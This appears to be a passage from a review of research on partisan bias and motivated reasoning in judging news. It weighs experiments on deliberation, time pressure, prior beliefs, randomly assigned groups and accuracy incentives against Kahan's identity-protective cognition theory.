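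The results changed when Cefala and colleagues looked at each subject separately. On science, which included public health and some conspiratorial claims, the gap grew by 4.1 points with each step up a five-level education scale. On immigration, it shrank by 4.5 points with each step. Higher puzzle scores narrowed the gap on inequality and may have widened it slightly on climate change. The two education results remain statistically significant after correcting for eight comparisons, but each rests on four questions, two with correct answers that favored one side and two that favored the other. Immigration and inequality are policy subjects too, so dividing news into hard and soft would not have predicted this pattern.

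The researchers' own explanation starts from a model of someone who wants to be right but also prefers some answers. He gains 1 for a correct answer he likes and only 1 − *v* for a correct answer he dislikes, where *v* is the strength of his preference. Suppose he has no idea beforehand whether a claim is true, and his impression of it is right with probability *q*. If the impression is unwelcome, following it gains him *q*(1 − *v*) on average and ignoring it gains him 1 − *q*. He does better to follow it only when

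*q* ≥ 1 / (2 − *v*)

With *v* at 0.5, the threshold is 0.67. A person whose impressions are right 60 per cent of the time will go with the answer he prefers, while one who is right 80 per cent of the time will accept an unwelcome one, so here ability reduces bias. But if the better judge also cares more, and his *v* is 0.8, the threshold rises to 0.83 and he too goes with the answer he prefers.

So the model predicts that ability will reduce bias only if able people do not hold stronger opinions. On science they did, and Cefala and colleagues suggest that attitudes to science matter more to the identity of people with high ability. Stronger opinions could make the most able people the most biased, even if Kahan is wrong that they use their ability to defend their views. Cefala and colleagues add that able people may also be better at recalling or producing evidence for what they believe,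 and their data do not separate the two explanations.

Participants then took the quiz again with a hint for each question that was right three times in four. When the hint contradicted their first answer, they changed it only 31 per cent of the time. They were 3.6 percentage points less likely to change it if that meant giving up an answer that suited them. On science questions, this reluctance to give up a suitable answer increased with puzzle scores, significantly in one analysis (*p* < .05) and just short of significance in another (*p* = .056). The result was stronger in an analysis that excluded everyone who had leaned the opposite way when revising, but that is weak evidence because selecting people by the outcome under study can itself create a pattern.

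Cefala and colleagues also think that bias is larger on harder questions. They compare their estimate of 18 points with the roughly 2 points Angelucci and Prat estimated from an easier quiz about political news. But the quizzes also differed in other ways, including how the researchers decided which answers suited whom. And even if hard questions increase everyone's bias, that wouldn't show that they increase it more in people with high ability.

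### When "myside bias" means something else

In *Susceptibility to misinformation is consistent across question framings and response modes*, Roozenbeek, Maertens and colleagues (2022) examined what predicts the ability to tell real news from fake, not whether people with high reflection scores are more or less partisan. They asked 2,622 Americans to judge ten real headlines and ten fake ones written by GPT-2, an early language model. The ability to tell the two apart correlated .43 with open-minded thinking, −.34 with conservatism, .25 with numeracy and .15 with CRT scores. They concluded that analytical thinking explains this ability less well than partisanship and myside bias do.

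They measured myside bias with the questionnaire on open-minded thinking, which asks how far people agree with statements about good thinking, such as the idea that people should look for reasons they might be wrong. They measured partisanship on a scale from very liberal to very conservative. Neither measure compares a person's belief in news that favours their side with their belief in news that goes against it. Conservatives were less accurate, but this does not show that they favoured their own side more than liberals did. The headline test's developers had also removed items whose political slant distorted the scores.

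Hubeny and colleagues gave people a similar questionnaire and measured their partisan bias, expecting open-minded people to be less biased. Open-minded people were better at telling true claims from false, but they showed slightly more bias on political headlines (.13, or .05 after adjusting for party) and slightly less on vaccines (−.12, not significant). Such a questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for measuring bias directly.

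The CRT's weak result is partly due to the test itself. Roozenbeek and colleagues used three questions with a reliability of only .58, and correcting for unreliability in the scores raises the correlation from .15 to .22. The same correction raises the correlation for numeracy from .25 to .42, close to the uncorrected figure for open-minded thinking, but it is doubtful because many participants had the top numeracy score.

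### How far apart are the results?

The estimates of amplification from the pooled American data and from Argentina look very different partly because the researchers used different units. The American estimate of 0.16 is for two standard deviations of both reflection and concordance. For one standard deviation of each, the American estimate is 0.04 (interval about 0.02 to 0.06) and the Argentine estimate is 0.016 (interval −0.006 to 0.037). The intervals overlap, so both could be estimates of the same small effect.

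In proportional terms, however, each standard deviation of reflection raised the concordance effect by more than a quarter in the American data but by about 2 per cent in Argentina. Concordance had a much larger effect in Argentina to begin with, perhaps because the statements came from named politicians whom voters already trusted or distrusted. An increase that matters for a mixed set of American headlines could make hardly any practical difference there.

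An effect of this size is also difficult to detect in a small study. If the true correlation between reflection and partisan bias were .1, researchers would need about 780 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Hubeny and colleagues aimed for 250 because correlation estimates usually stabilise at around that sample size. That was enough to detect the correlations of about .3 with truth sensitivity, but not to distinguish a correlation of .1 with bias from zero. Borghi and colleagues had 504 participants. Samples of this size can produce a small positive correlation in one study and a small negative one in the next, even if the true correlation is the same in both.

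## What happens when people are made to think more, or less?

People who do well on reflection tests may judge news better for reasons that have little to do with how hard they think about it at the time. Gawronski and colleagues give the example of high scorers who often look up fact-checks, and so may recognise a false story at once from what they have learned. High scores would still correlate with accurate judgements, but telling other people to slow down would not give them the same knowledge.

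To find out how thinking affects people's judgments, researchers have to vary how much thinking people can do. They randomly assign participants to judge headlines with or without time to think, so that the two groups have, on average, the same knowledge, ability and politics. Any difference in their judgments must then come from the chance to think. Extra time should widen the partisan gap if Kahan is right, and reduce mistakes about both sides' news if the classical account is right.

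### Two answers to one headline

In a 2020 experiment, Bago and colleagues showed 1,012 Mechanical Turk workers 16 headlines each, four for every combination of true or false and Democratic or Republican. Participants answered yes or no to whether each headline described "an event that actually happened in an accurate way".

About 600 of the participants answered twice for each headline. Before seeing it, they memorised a pattern of five dots in a four-by-four grid. They then had seven seconds to read the headline and answer while remembering the pattern. Afterwards, they saw the same headline again and answered with no dots to remember and no deadline. The other 400 or so saw each headline once and took as long as they liked.

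The dots and the deadline both restrict deliberation. Deliberation needs working memory, which holds a small amount of information for immediate use, and the dots take up part of it. People in a pretest took an average of seven seconds to read a headline, so the seven-second deadline left little time to reconsider. The group that answered once served as a check, because people who have just given an answer may be reluctant to change it.

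Bago and colleagues first tried the procedure on 623 other people, using headlines with no political content, which nobody has a partisan reason to believe or reject. People told true headlines from false ones better when they could deliberate.

With political headlines, too, people believed fewer false headlines on their second answer than on their first, and about as many true ones. The odds of accepting a true headline, divided by the odds of accepting a false one, were about 1.4 times as large on the second answer as on the first (interaction between headline truth and answer order, *b* = 0.36 on a logarithmic scale, 95 per cent interval 0.20 to 0.52).

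People rated concordant headlines as more accurate than discordant ones, and the gap was nearly the same on both answers (interaction *b* = 0.004). Kahan's theory predicts that it would grow. But the interval around that estimate runs from −0.16 to 0.17, and the effect of concordance was only 0.21, so the gap could have grown or shrunk by a large part of its size without the researchers detecting it.

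The table sets these results, and those from the group that answered once, beside Kahan's predictions.

| Kind of headline | Kahan's prediction for more thought | Second answer compared with first | One unhurried answer compared with a hurried one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordant, true | More belief | No clear change | No clear change |
| Concordant, false | More belief | Less belief | Less belief |
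| Discordant, true | Less belief | No clear change | More belief |
| Discordant, false | Less belief | Less belief | Less belief |

The last column shows that people under pressure are less likely to believe true discordant headlines. A Trump supporter, for example, is more likely to reject the headline about Michael Cohen under pressure than when he can take his time. Pressure does not change his belief in a true headline that favours Trump, so his partisan discounting is greater when he is hurried. Some of the discounting of true news therefore seems to come from too little thought, which is the opposite of what Kahan's theory implies.

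This evidence is weaker than the rest. Bago and colleagues had not planned the comparison in advance, and the interaction behind it was only just significant (*p* = 0.035). People who answered twice also did not become more willing to believe true discordant headlines the second time. The researchers attributed this to anchoring, meaning that people stuck to their first answer. Their second answers to discordant headlines were less accurate than the answers of people who responded only once. But anchoring also appeared with non-political headlines and not with concordant ones, and it is unclear why people would more readily revise their judgements of news that suits them.

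### Time limits with and without news sources

Bago's headlines appeared with their sources, so people with time to think may have used it to look at the outlet's name instead of weighing the claim.

In the second of their four experiments, Gawronski and colleagues showed 730 Democrats and Republicans headlines without sources. They told half to report their first reaction to each headline within seven seconds, and the other half to read it carefully and think about their answer, with no time limit. Among the 361 participants who judged whether headlines were true, the careful readers were better at telling true headlines from false ones (higher d′, *p* = 0.005), so thinking helps people judge the claim as well as the outlet.

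The gain from careful reading was small, accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation by the researchers' measure. A headline's fit with the reader's politics accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation in thresholds. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, since every participant saw headlines from both sides but belonged to only one of the two time groups. Partisan bias did not differ reliably between hurried and careful readers (*p* = 0.39). Among participants who decided whether to share the headlines, careful reading did not reliably change d′ or partisan bias.

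*Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* reports a similar experiment with 760 Americans, half of whom had to answer within six seconds. Unlike in Bago's experiment, participants had no dots to remember and could see the headlines' sources. The time limit lowered accuracy from 72.7 to 69.6 per cent and d′ from 1.44 to 1.17. It impaired judgements of true and false headlines about equally, whereas in Bago's experiment mostly judgements of false ones suffered. People were readier to call a headline true when it matched their politics, by the same amount in both groups (an effect of 0.21, with a difference between groups of 0.00 and an interval from −0.08 to 0.08).

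One result in this experiment weakly supports Kahan. Among people with no time limit, concordance had a larger effect on those with higher CRT scores (an increase of 0.11, interval 0.01 to 0.22). Among people given six seconds, this increase almost disappeared. If good reasoners use deliberation to favour their own side, taking away their time should produce this pattern. But the difference between the two increases, 0.10, could easily be due to chance (interval −0.05 to 0.24).

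Reading in a hurry also makes people somewhat worse at judging the accuracy of news in everyday life. Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026), in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, had 110 people judge new stories from major outlets on their own phones, three times a day for two weeks. Participants were randomly shown the original headline, a paraphrase, or a version to which the AI model GPT-4 had added false information. Sometimes they had only seven seconds to read it, but they always had unlimited time to rate its accuracy from 1 to 5.

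The reading limit raised ratings of false news by 0.22 points and left ratings of true news about the same. Without the limit, true news was rated 1.09 points higher than false news, and the limit reduced that gap by about a quarter. This is evidence about accuracy, not partisan bias.

### Telling people to rely on reason or emotion

Martel and colleagues ran four experiments, with 3,884 participants, in which they gave people advice on how to think. One group read that many people believe reason leads to good decisions, and was told to rely on reason when assessing headlines. Another group read the same advice about emotion. Three of the experiments also had a control group, which received no such advice. Participants rated headlines on a scale from 1, "definitely false", to 6, "definitely true".

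People told to rely on emotion rated false headlines 0.12 points higher than the control group did, but their ratings of true headlines did not differ reliably. People told to rely on reason were no better than the control group at telling true from false, perhaps because most participants thought they were already using reason. On a five-point scale, the control group rated their own use of reason at 3.9, the reason group at 4.1 and the emotion group at 2.9. The experiments therefore mainly compare ordinary judgement with judgement that relies more on emotion.

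People in the reason group did not believe their own side's false headlines more than people in the emotion group did, although they should have if people reason to protect their political identity. Trump supporters rated such headlines 3.15 in the reason group and 3.16 in the emotion group, and Clinton supporters rated them 2.76 and 2.88. Neither difference was significant, and the effect of the instructions did not depend reliably on whether a headline suited the reader's politics (*p* = 0.34).

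The harm from emotion is uncertain. In the fourth experiment, with 1,175 people from Lucid, the instructions had no effect, possibly because participants followed them less closely. Martel and colleagues decided to combine the four experiments only after running them, and in the combined data the overall test of whether the instructions changed discernment was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). The purpose of the instructions was also easy to guess, so some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

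### When thinking makes no difference, or makes things worse

Making people hold something in memory does not always make them worse at judging news. In *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026) asked 634 people at Chilean universities, nearly all of them students, to judge 32 headlines about COVID-19. Participants had to remember a five-digit number while they judged half of the headlines, and for the other half they recalled the number before they saw the headline.

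The memory load taxed participants, who remembered fewer digits and took longer over the headlines, 8.7 seconds on average instead of 8.0. But they accepted about as many false headlines with the load (9.2 per cent) as without it (8.4 per cent), and d′, which measures how well people tell true headlines from false ones, was almost identical at 2.76 and 2.78.

The task may have been too easy for the load to matter. A d′ of 2.8 is about five times what Gawronski and colleagues found with their partisan headlines, and these participants made few mistakes that extra thought could have corrected. There was also no deadline, so they could make up for the load by taking longer. Puebla and colleagues caution that their result does not rule out an effect of load. The result suggests that the benefit of deliberation depends on the material and on what keeps people from deliberating.

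In an experiment on climate change, thinking more pushed some people away from the truth. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, gave Americans short arguments for and against the view that humans are dangerously warming the planet. One argument against it was that twentieth-century warming lies within the natural range of the past 3,000 years. In two studies, with 1,007 and 1,266 people, some participants had to remember a dot pattern and answer within 28 seconds, while others had neither constraint. All participants rated their agreement with each argument from 0 to 100.

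People who accepted human-caused climate change agreed with the sceptical arguments about 8 points less when they could think freely. People who denied it agreed with them more, by 13 points in the first study and 10 in the second. On average, thinking freely moved people about five points towards the scientific consensus, but that was because deniers were only about 15 per cent of the sample. The classical account, at least in its simple form, predicts that deliberation will help both groups.

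The results did not support Kahan's theory either. Once the researchers controlled for people's beliefs about climate change, deliberation did not increase the effect of party (*p* = 0.77 and 0.79). When they could think freely, Republicans who accepted climate change agreed with the sceptical arguments about 6 points less, and Republicans who denied it agreed about 14 points more. Party loyalty would have moved both groups in the same direction.

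Deliberation made no reliable difference to agreement with the arguments for climate change, whatever people believed. Bago and colleagues suspected that people had heard those arguments before and already knew what they thought of them, so they asked another 4,733 people how familiar each argument was. The less familiar an argument was, the more deliberation tended to strengthen the influence of existing beliefs (a correlation of −.64). The same may apply to headlines. Readers can easily check a short, far-fetched story against general knowledge that supporters of both parties share, but they have little except their opinion of the subject to judge a new technical claim by.

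### Stories that clash with their source

People may also think harder when a story surprises them. Petrova (2026), in *How partisan loyalty affects our ability to spot false claims*, describes two experiments by Diane Jackson and Jennifer Hoewe of Purdue University, the first with students and the second with adults from across the United States. Participants chose a news outlet from a list of openly liberal and conservative ones, then read a story about mask mandates or the teaching of critical race theory in schools. The researchers randomly chose whether the story took a liberal or a conservative line, so some people who had chosen a conservative outlet read a liberal story. Every story contained false claims.

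When the story fitted what partisans expected from the outlet, they reported little mental effort, believed the story and agreed with it. When it clashed with their expectations, they reported more effort and rated the story as less accurate. The clash had the largest effect on people with strong party loyalties. Jackson and Hoewe concluded that broken expectations make readers monitor their own thinking and notice false claims.

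Partisan discounting would produce the same ratings. Strong partisans tend to choose outlets on their own side, so for most of them a story that clashed with the outlet also clashed with their politics. Every story was false, so rejecting one always counted as good judgement. Without true stories, we can't tell whether these readers had become more accurate or just hostile to unwelcome news. The measure of effort is also doubtful because it included questions about whether the story was surprising given its source. A clash would raise scores on those questions even if the reader had not thought any harder.

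If the extra effort was real, partisans were scrutinising unwelcome news and accepting welcome news with less scrutiny, which fits Kunda's account of directional goals. The time-limit experiments count against this being a general habit. If it were, people with unlimited time should have used it to scrutinise unwelcome headlines, and so shown a wider partisan gap than hurried people. None of those experiments found a wider gap.

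### A few seconds more

The headline experiments compared quick judgements with only slightly slower ones. In the pilot for the six-second experiment, people with no time limit typically answered in 6.9 seconds. Gawronski's careful readers took about four minutes longer over the whole study than the hurried ones, or roughly four seconds for each of the 60 headlines.

Kahan's theory concerns more sustained reasoning than that. Someone who spends an evening looking for reasons to doubt the Cohen story might end up more partisan than he began, and an experiment that gives him a few more seconds would not detect the change. People who read the climate arguments at their own pace came closer to this kind of thinking, and it strengthened their existing view of the climate.

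Deadlines also cut reading short. If the limit equals the average reading time, slower readers may not finish the headline and may have to guess. People who see a headline twice, as in Bago's experiment, also get a second chance to read it. Some of the benefit that researchers attribute to deliberation may therefore come from reading the headline properly. Bago and colleagues add that their participants believed few false headlines to begin with, so the sample may have missed the people who are most easily fooled.

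None of these experiments shows why the partisan gap is already present in people's fast answers. Researchers changed how long or in what way people thought, but not what people wanted to be true. A quick rejection could come from a wish or from prior beliefs, and in either case the gap would appear in the first answer and could survive into the second. In their climate paper, Bago and colleagues accept that political motives may act mainly on people's intuitions, which deliberation then sometimes corrects.

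Some evidence suggests that belonging to a group can be enough to create a bias. ScienceUpFirst's *Understanding partisan bias in judgments of misinformation* summarises a 2026 experiment in which researchers assigned 1,400 Americans to groups, and the participants more readily accepted information that suited their assigned group. If the groups were new to them, their earlier beliefs could hardly explain this result.

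## Does partisan discounting come from motives or from prior beliefs?

It is hard to tell whether motives or prior beliefs make people's quick judgements partisan, because prior beliefs alone can produce most of the patterns that people take as signs of a motive.

### A gap without a motive

As with the Cohen headline, two people can apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same report and still disagree about it. Suppose the report is that a new policy has cut crime, and both think it three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Each should multiply their odds by three. If the first person gave the claim a 70 per cent chance beforehand, their odds go from 70:30 to 210:30, or 88 per cent. If the second gave it a 20 per cent chance, their odds go from 20:80 to 60:80, or 43 per cent. The gap between them narrows only from 50 points to about 45.

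Many experiments ask people to judge the source or the quality of the evidence instead of the claim, and prior beliefs affect those judgements too. Suppose both readers think there is an even chance that the source is reliable and always reports the truth. Otherwise it picks its story by tossing a coin. Such a source reports the claim 75 per cent of the time if it is true and 25 per cent if it is false, so this is the same example as before. If *p* is a reader's prior belief in the claim, then their trust in the source after it reports the claim should be

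½*p* / (½*p* + ¼) = *p* / (*p* + ½)

The same formula gives their trust after the opposite report if 1 − *p* takes the place of *p*.

| | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the claim before the report | 70% | 20% |
| Belief after a report that the policy worked | 88% | 43% |
| Trust in the source after that report | 58% | 29% |
| Trust in the source after the opposite report | 38% | 62% |

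Each reader trusts the source about 20 or 30 points more when it agrees with them. If the first reader supports the party behind the policy and the second opposes it, their ratings look just like partisan bias, although neither cares how the question turns out. Bago and colleagues point out that someone who sees evidence against their beliefs can reasonably conclude that the source is unreliable, since the alternative is that much of what they believe is wrong.

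People rely heavily on prior beliefs when they judge political arguments. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three experiments in which people's beliefs about a topic influenced their ratings of an argument more than the argument's quality did.

### What else changes with the result

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise the two designs that researchers most often use to show that political motives affect reasoning. In the first, called outcome switching, everyone reads about the same methods, but the result suits some people's politics and not others'. Kahan's gun tables are an example. In the second, called party cues, everyone reads the same information, but the researchers vary which party endorses it.

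Both designs assign people at random, but random assignment shows that a motive caused the difference only if the treatment changed nothing else that affects people's answers, a condition called excludability. Switching a result changes whether it fits a person's political identity, but it usually also changes whether it fits their prior beliefs. A liberal who wants gun control to work probably also thinks that it does. A party's endorsement can also carry information, because a voter who trusts her party's judgement has some reason to think better of a policy it supports.

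*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,500 Americans. Participants rated an argument about a real ballot measure about 10 points higher, out of 100, when it agreed with their initial view of the measure. An endorsement from their own party's politicians influenced how they would vote more than twice as much as an argument in favour did. Little and Nunnari note that rational people would also give these answers if they sincerely believed that their party supports better policies.

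A Spanish study shows how hard it is to separate motives from prior beliefs. In *Heart over mind* (Trucharte, Valiente and colleagues, 2025), 891 voters judged how far politicians' words contradicted their actions. In one example, the conservative leader Pablo Casado promised loyalty to the government in March 2020 and then, in September, called for an investigation of its handling of the pandemic. Left-wing participants saw greater contradictions in the right-wing politicians' conduct, which Trucharte and colleagues interpret as motivated reasoning. But someone who already thought Casado untrustworthy would have given the same answer without any wish to see him as inconsistent.

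The confound can also hide a motive or make its effect vary from question to question. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* reports that Republicans and Democrats read numerical tables about the pandemic equally well, but that people's accuracy varied widely between scenarios with identical numbers. The paper suggests, in an explanation proposed after seeing the results, that the standard design mixes up people's prior beliefs about the facts with their political identity.

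### Measuring prior beliefs

One remedy is to ask people what they believe before they see the evidence. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand did this in three studies that kept the standard design, reported in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021). After they adjusted for prior beliefs, political identity still affected how people judged the evidence, but no more among sophisticated thinkers than among others. The influence of prior beliefs was fairly consistently greater among more sophisticated thinkers.

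Another explanation for Kahan's original result is that good reasoners may judge evidence more consistently by what they already think is true. Because Democrats and Republicans start from different beliefs, this would push them apart even if nobody was defending a party. *Bayesian or biased?*, which compares people's updated beliefs with an unbiased benchmark, also reports evidence against the idea that sophistication magnifies politically biased thinking.

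The effect of identity that remains after this adjustment is harder to interpret. In their national sample, Stagnaro and colleagues also found that most of the partisan advantage remained after they adjusted for beliefs about the policy. Such an effect may come from motives or from beliefs that the researchers did not measure. For example, two people may both say there is a 60 per cent chance that a gun ban reduces crime, though one has read a dozen studies and the other is guessing. They should respond differently to a new study, and if Democrats are more likely to have read the research, the difference will look like an effect of party.

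Hutmacher and colleagues describe an experiment by Celniker and Ditto (2024) that measured wishes and beliefs separately by asking participants whether they supported a policy and whether they thought it was effective. Participants then rated the methods of an invented study, and only some of them knew its results. Those who did not know the results had no reason to favour either answer, so their ratings served as a baseline. Both wishes and prior beliefs biased the ratings of participants who knew the results.

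### Prior beliefs that began as wishes

Adjusting for prior beliefs does not fully rule out motivated reasoning, because those beliefs may themselves come from motives. Suppose a woman has spent years dismissing evidence that gun bans work because she did not want it to be true. She now believes the bans fail, and her judgement of a new study may follow sensibly from that belief. Researchers who adjust for the belief remove part of the effect they are looking for. Motives can also come from beliefs. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that people may want something to be true because they sincerely believe that it is.

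Little and Nunnari acknowledge that a motive that affected only prior beliefs would be almost impossible to detect in an experiment. Someone who believes something out of loyalty would respond to new evidence in the same way as someone who believes it for good reasons. Little and Nunnari add that such a motive does less harm in the long run, because people who then process evidence fairly will eventually agree.

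The two readers from the crime example could converge quickly. After five independent reports, each three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the first reader's belief would be above 99 per cent and the second's about 98. But both would have to see all five reports and keep agreeing on how strong the evidence in each one is. People who follow different news outlets may do neither.

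In *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, Merola argues that a test will succeed only if researchers manipulate the motive itself, and says most scholars now agree. The next experiments either do this or give people information that their prior beliefs cannot help them judge.

### News that carries no information

Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, asked people politically charged factual questions. One question gave the rate of murder and manslaughter in 2008, before Barack Obama became president (54 per million Americans), and asked for the rate in 2016. Participants gave a guess they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the right answer was above or below their guess. The message came from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong, and participants judged how likely it was to have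 come from True News.

Suppose a Republican guesses 60, meaning he thinks the answer is as likely to be above 60 as below it. To him, a message that the answer is greater than 60 is therefore as likely to be true as false, so he can learn nothing from it about who sent it. Likewise, in the crime example, a reader with a prior belief of 50 per cent would trust the source as much after the report as before.

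Thaler's model describes a person's trust in the message, *a*, when the chance of True News beforehand was *t*:

logit *a* = logit *t* + log [P(answer above guess) / P(answer below guess)] + *φm*

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. This version is for a message that the answer is above the person's guess. The middle term is the evidence, and it equals zero because of how Thaler asked for the guess. In the last term, *m* is how much more the person would like the message to be true than false, and *φ* is how much such wishes affect the person's beliefs. If *φ* is zero, the person will trust welcome and unwelcome messages equally.

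Thaler ran the experiment on Mechanical Turk in June 2018. His main analysis covers 897 people who preferred one party to the other. They rated welcome messages 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than unwelcome ones, with a standard error of 0.6. If the averages were about 62 and 53 per cent, evidence about 1.4 times as likely if a message was true as if it was false would produce the same gap. Wanting a message to be true therefore had less effect than the report in the crime example, which was three times as likely if the claim was true as if it was false.

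The gap appeared on eight of the nine political topics and was larger among stronger partisans. Thaler also included neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. People trusted welcome political news about 4 points more than messages about the neutral questions, and unwelcome political news about 5 points less. A second experiment a year later confirmed the main results.

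The design also provides some evidence that prior beliefs come partly from motives. If someone's guess is too high, Fake News says the answer is even higher, and True News says it is lower. If people's mistakes reflect what they wanted to believe, they should put more trust in the message that pushes them further into error. On political questions, people trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News, and 3.4 points more after Thaler adjusted for which party the message favoured. They did not trust Fake News more on neutral questions.

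Thaler tested whether people were answering to support their party rather than saying what they believed. Answers counted towards a $10 bonus, but some people will give up money to make a political statement. He let half of the participants revise their guesses after seeing the message. Someone who answered only to support their party would already have done so in the first guess, and would have no reason to move further in the same direction. People were more likely to revise their guesses in the direction of messages that suited their party. This difference nearly disappeared once Thaler took account of how much they trusted each message, which suggests that the trust was sincere.

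The argument depends on the first guess being the true midpoint of what a person believes. A Republican might hastily guess 60, then see a message saying the rate was higher and recall several stories about rising crime. He would then reasonably trust the message because of what he had read, not because he wanted it to be true. Thaler found that people spent about the same time on welcome messages (14.6 seconds) as on unwelcome ones (14.8), so they did not seem to think longer about news they liked. But what they recalled in that time may still have been one-sided, because of either their motives or their prior beliefs.

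The participants were real partisans judging real political questions, so in those respects the result applies to politics outside the experiment. The messages were much less like real news, with no details, no familiar outlet and nothing to check against general knowledge. Little and Nunnari make the same criticism of artificial signals in general. A nine-point shift in confidence could change many yes-or-no answers if most readers of a headline are undecided, but very few if they are not. Thaler's result therefore shows that wishes affect trust in political news, but it does not show how much of the gap in headline studies they explain.

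### Teams assigned at random

Researchers can also remove the influence of prior beliefs by assigning people to new groups. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) did this in the experiments with randomly assigned groups mentioned earlier, two studies with a total of 1,411 Americans. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, their results show that bias can occur without a difference in knowledge.

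In the experiment that the Association describes, more than 600 people took a fake personality test like the quizzes on BuzzFeed. The researchers randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team, then asked them whether a series of statements were true. Some flattered Spain, such as the claim that it has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece, and others flattered Greece. People had a lower threshold for accepting statements that suited their team, although the teams did not differ in what they knew beforehand.

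Because participants were assigned to teams at random, this is the clearest evidence that belonging to a group can bias judgements of truth without prior beliefs. Hubeny says such a bias is "probably" due to motivation, but there are other possible explanations. Participants may have played along with the team they were given. Those who thought well of themselves may also have inferred, on learning that their personality belonged with Spain, that Spaniards are rather clever. That inference would be weak, but it wouldn't require wanting Spain to win.

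The experiment also does not support Kahan's explanation of identity-protective cognition, which is that people follow their group because they could lose friends by disagreeing with it. Members of Team Spain have no friends on the team and will not hear of it after the experiment. If they are biased, it is probably because people like to think well of any group they belong to, even one that means little to them.

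People care far more about their party than about these teams, which should make the motive stronger. But they also know much more about politics than about Spanish Nobel Prizes, so prior beliefs have more influence on what they accept. The experiment shows that a motive can produce a gap in thresholds like the one in the headline studies, but not how much of that gap comes from motive when someone who has voted Republican for thirty years reads about Trump.

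### Learning the party's position first

Little and Nunnari designed a test to use realistic political information. It relies on the fact that a Bayesian reaches the same belief whatever order the evidence comes in. Suppose a Bayesian voter starts with even odds that a ballot measure is good, then gets an endorsement that doubles those odds and an argument that triples them. She will end up at 6 to 1, or 86 per cent, whichever comes first. But if learning first that her party opposes the measure makes a voter ignore the argument for it, the order will affect her final belief.

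In their first experiment, each participant considered six real ballot measures, including a 2024 proposal for ranked-choice voting in Colorado. All the measures had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could choose which politicians to name without deceiving anyone. Some participants saw the politicians' endorsements before an argument, and others saw them after it. Endorsements had no more influence when they came first, and if anything slightly less. The estimates were precise enough to rule out a substantial effect of the kind that motivated reasoning would produce.

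In the second experiment, nobody saw any endorsements. The researchers randomly assigned participants to write an argument for or against the measure. Some learned their side before reading four pieces of information, and others only afterwards. Among those who learned it afterwards, people assigned to argue for the measure were about 7 per cent more likely to say they would vote for it than people assigned to argue against it. Among those who knew from the start, the difference was nearly 12 per cent. Little and Nunnari conclude that motivated reasoning about politics is less common than people think and arises mainly when people are arguing.

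This resembles politics more closely than Thaler's messages do, but the first experiment used measures with support in both parties. Kahan's theory covers only questions where a person's position is a sign of party membership, which is unlikely for such measures. The null result is therefore weak evidence about guns or climate change. The method also requires people to take in some information before they know which side it helps. Readers usually know that about a headline as soon as they read it, so the method would be hard to use on news about Trump or Clinton.

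Other evidence suggests that people use party endorsements partly as information. In two large experiments on why endorsements influence opinion, Tappin and McKay (2026, *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*) found that people relied on them less after reading about the policy itself. This makes sense if an endorsement stands in for facts a voter lacks. Getting people to think harder did not reduce the endorsements' influence.

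### Paying for the right answer

Paying people for correct answers can change their motives without changing what they know. If partisan discounting came only from sincere prior beliefs, and people were already trying to answer well, payment should have little effect on it.

Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, ran four experiments with 3,364 Americans, some of whom could earn money by correctly judging whether political headlines were true. Payment made people more accurate and reduced partisan bias by about 30 per cent. Most of the change came from true news that favoured the other party, which people believed more when paid (*d* = 0.47, about half a standard deviation). Payment also closed about half of the gap in accuracy between conservatives and liberals. Asking people to be accurate, without paying them,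 also worked.

In another condition, people earned money by picking out headlines that their political allies would like, and their accuracy fell. This result fits the identity-based model that Jay Van Bavel, one of Rathje's co-authors, published with Andrea Pereira in 2018. In the model, people want to be accurate, but they also want things a party can give them, such as belonging and status. When these identity goals outweigh accuracy, people tend to believe what suits the party. Paying people to be accurate should therefore shift the balance towards the truth, and paying them to please allies should shift it back.

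Hutmacher and colleagues treat wanting the truth and wanting one's party to be right as separate goals, so someone can care a great deal about both. On another view, which they attribute to the 2020 critique by Tappin and colleagues, the more someone wants a particular answer, the less they care about accuracy. If the goals are separate, paying people to be accurate can outweigh a partisan wish without weakening it, and the bias should return when the payments stop.

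Payment may also change people's answers without changing their beliefs. A Trump supporter may already have thought the Cohen story was probably true but marked it false out of loyalty. If he marks it true when money is at stake, the payment has only revealed what he believed. He may also answer as he expects a fact-checker would, without believing it. Either way, measured belief in true news from the other side rises, as it would if payment had changed his mind.

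Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar examined whether partisan divisions over political facts shrink when being wrong has a cost. PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020) reports their conclusion that the divisions are mostly sincere, which suggests that people aren't just giving answers that favor their party. Peterson warns that higher costs might reduce the divisions more. Even sincere answers wouldn't show whether partisan discounting comes from motives or prior beliefs, because people can sincerely believe what they wanted to believe.

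Paying people for accuracy seems to help less when the facts are new to them. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* describes an experiment in which 350 Mechanical Turk workers read 20 short messages about research findings on politics, society and science. The researchers chose findings that few people would know and reversed half of them. Half of the workers earned a 10-cent bonus for each message they classified correctly. The bonus did little to change their partisan beliefs.

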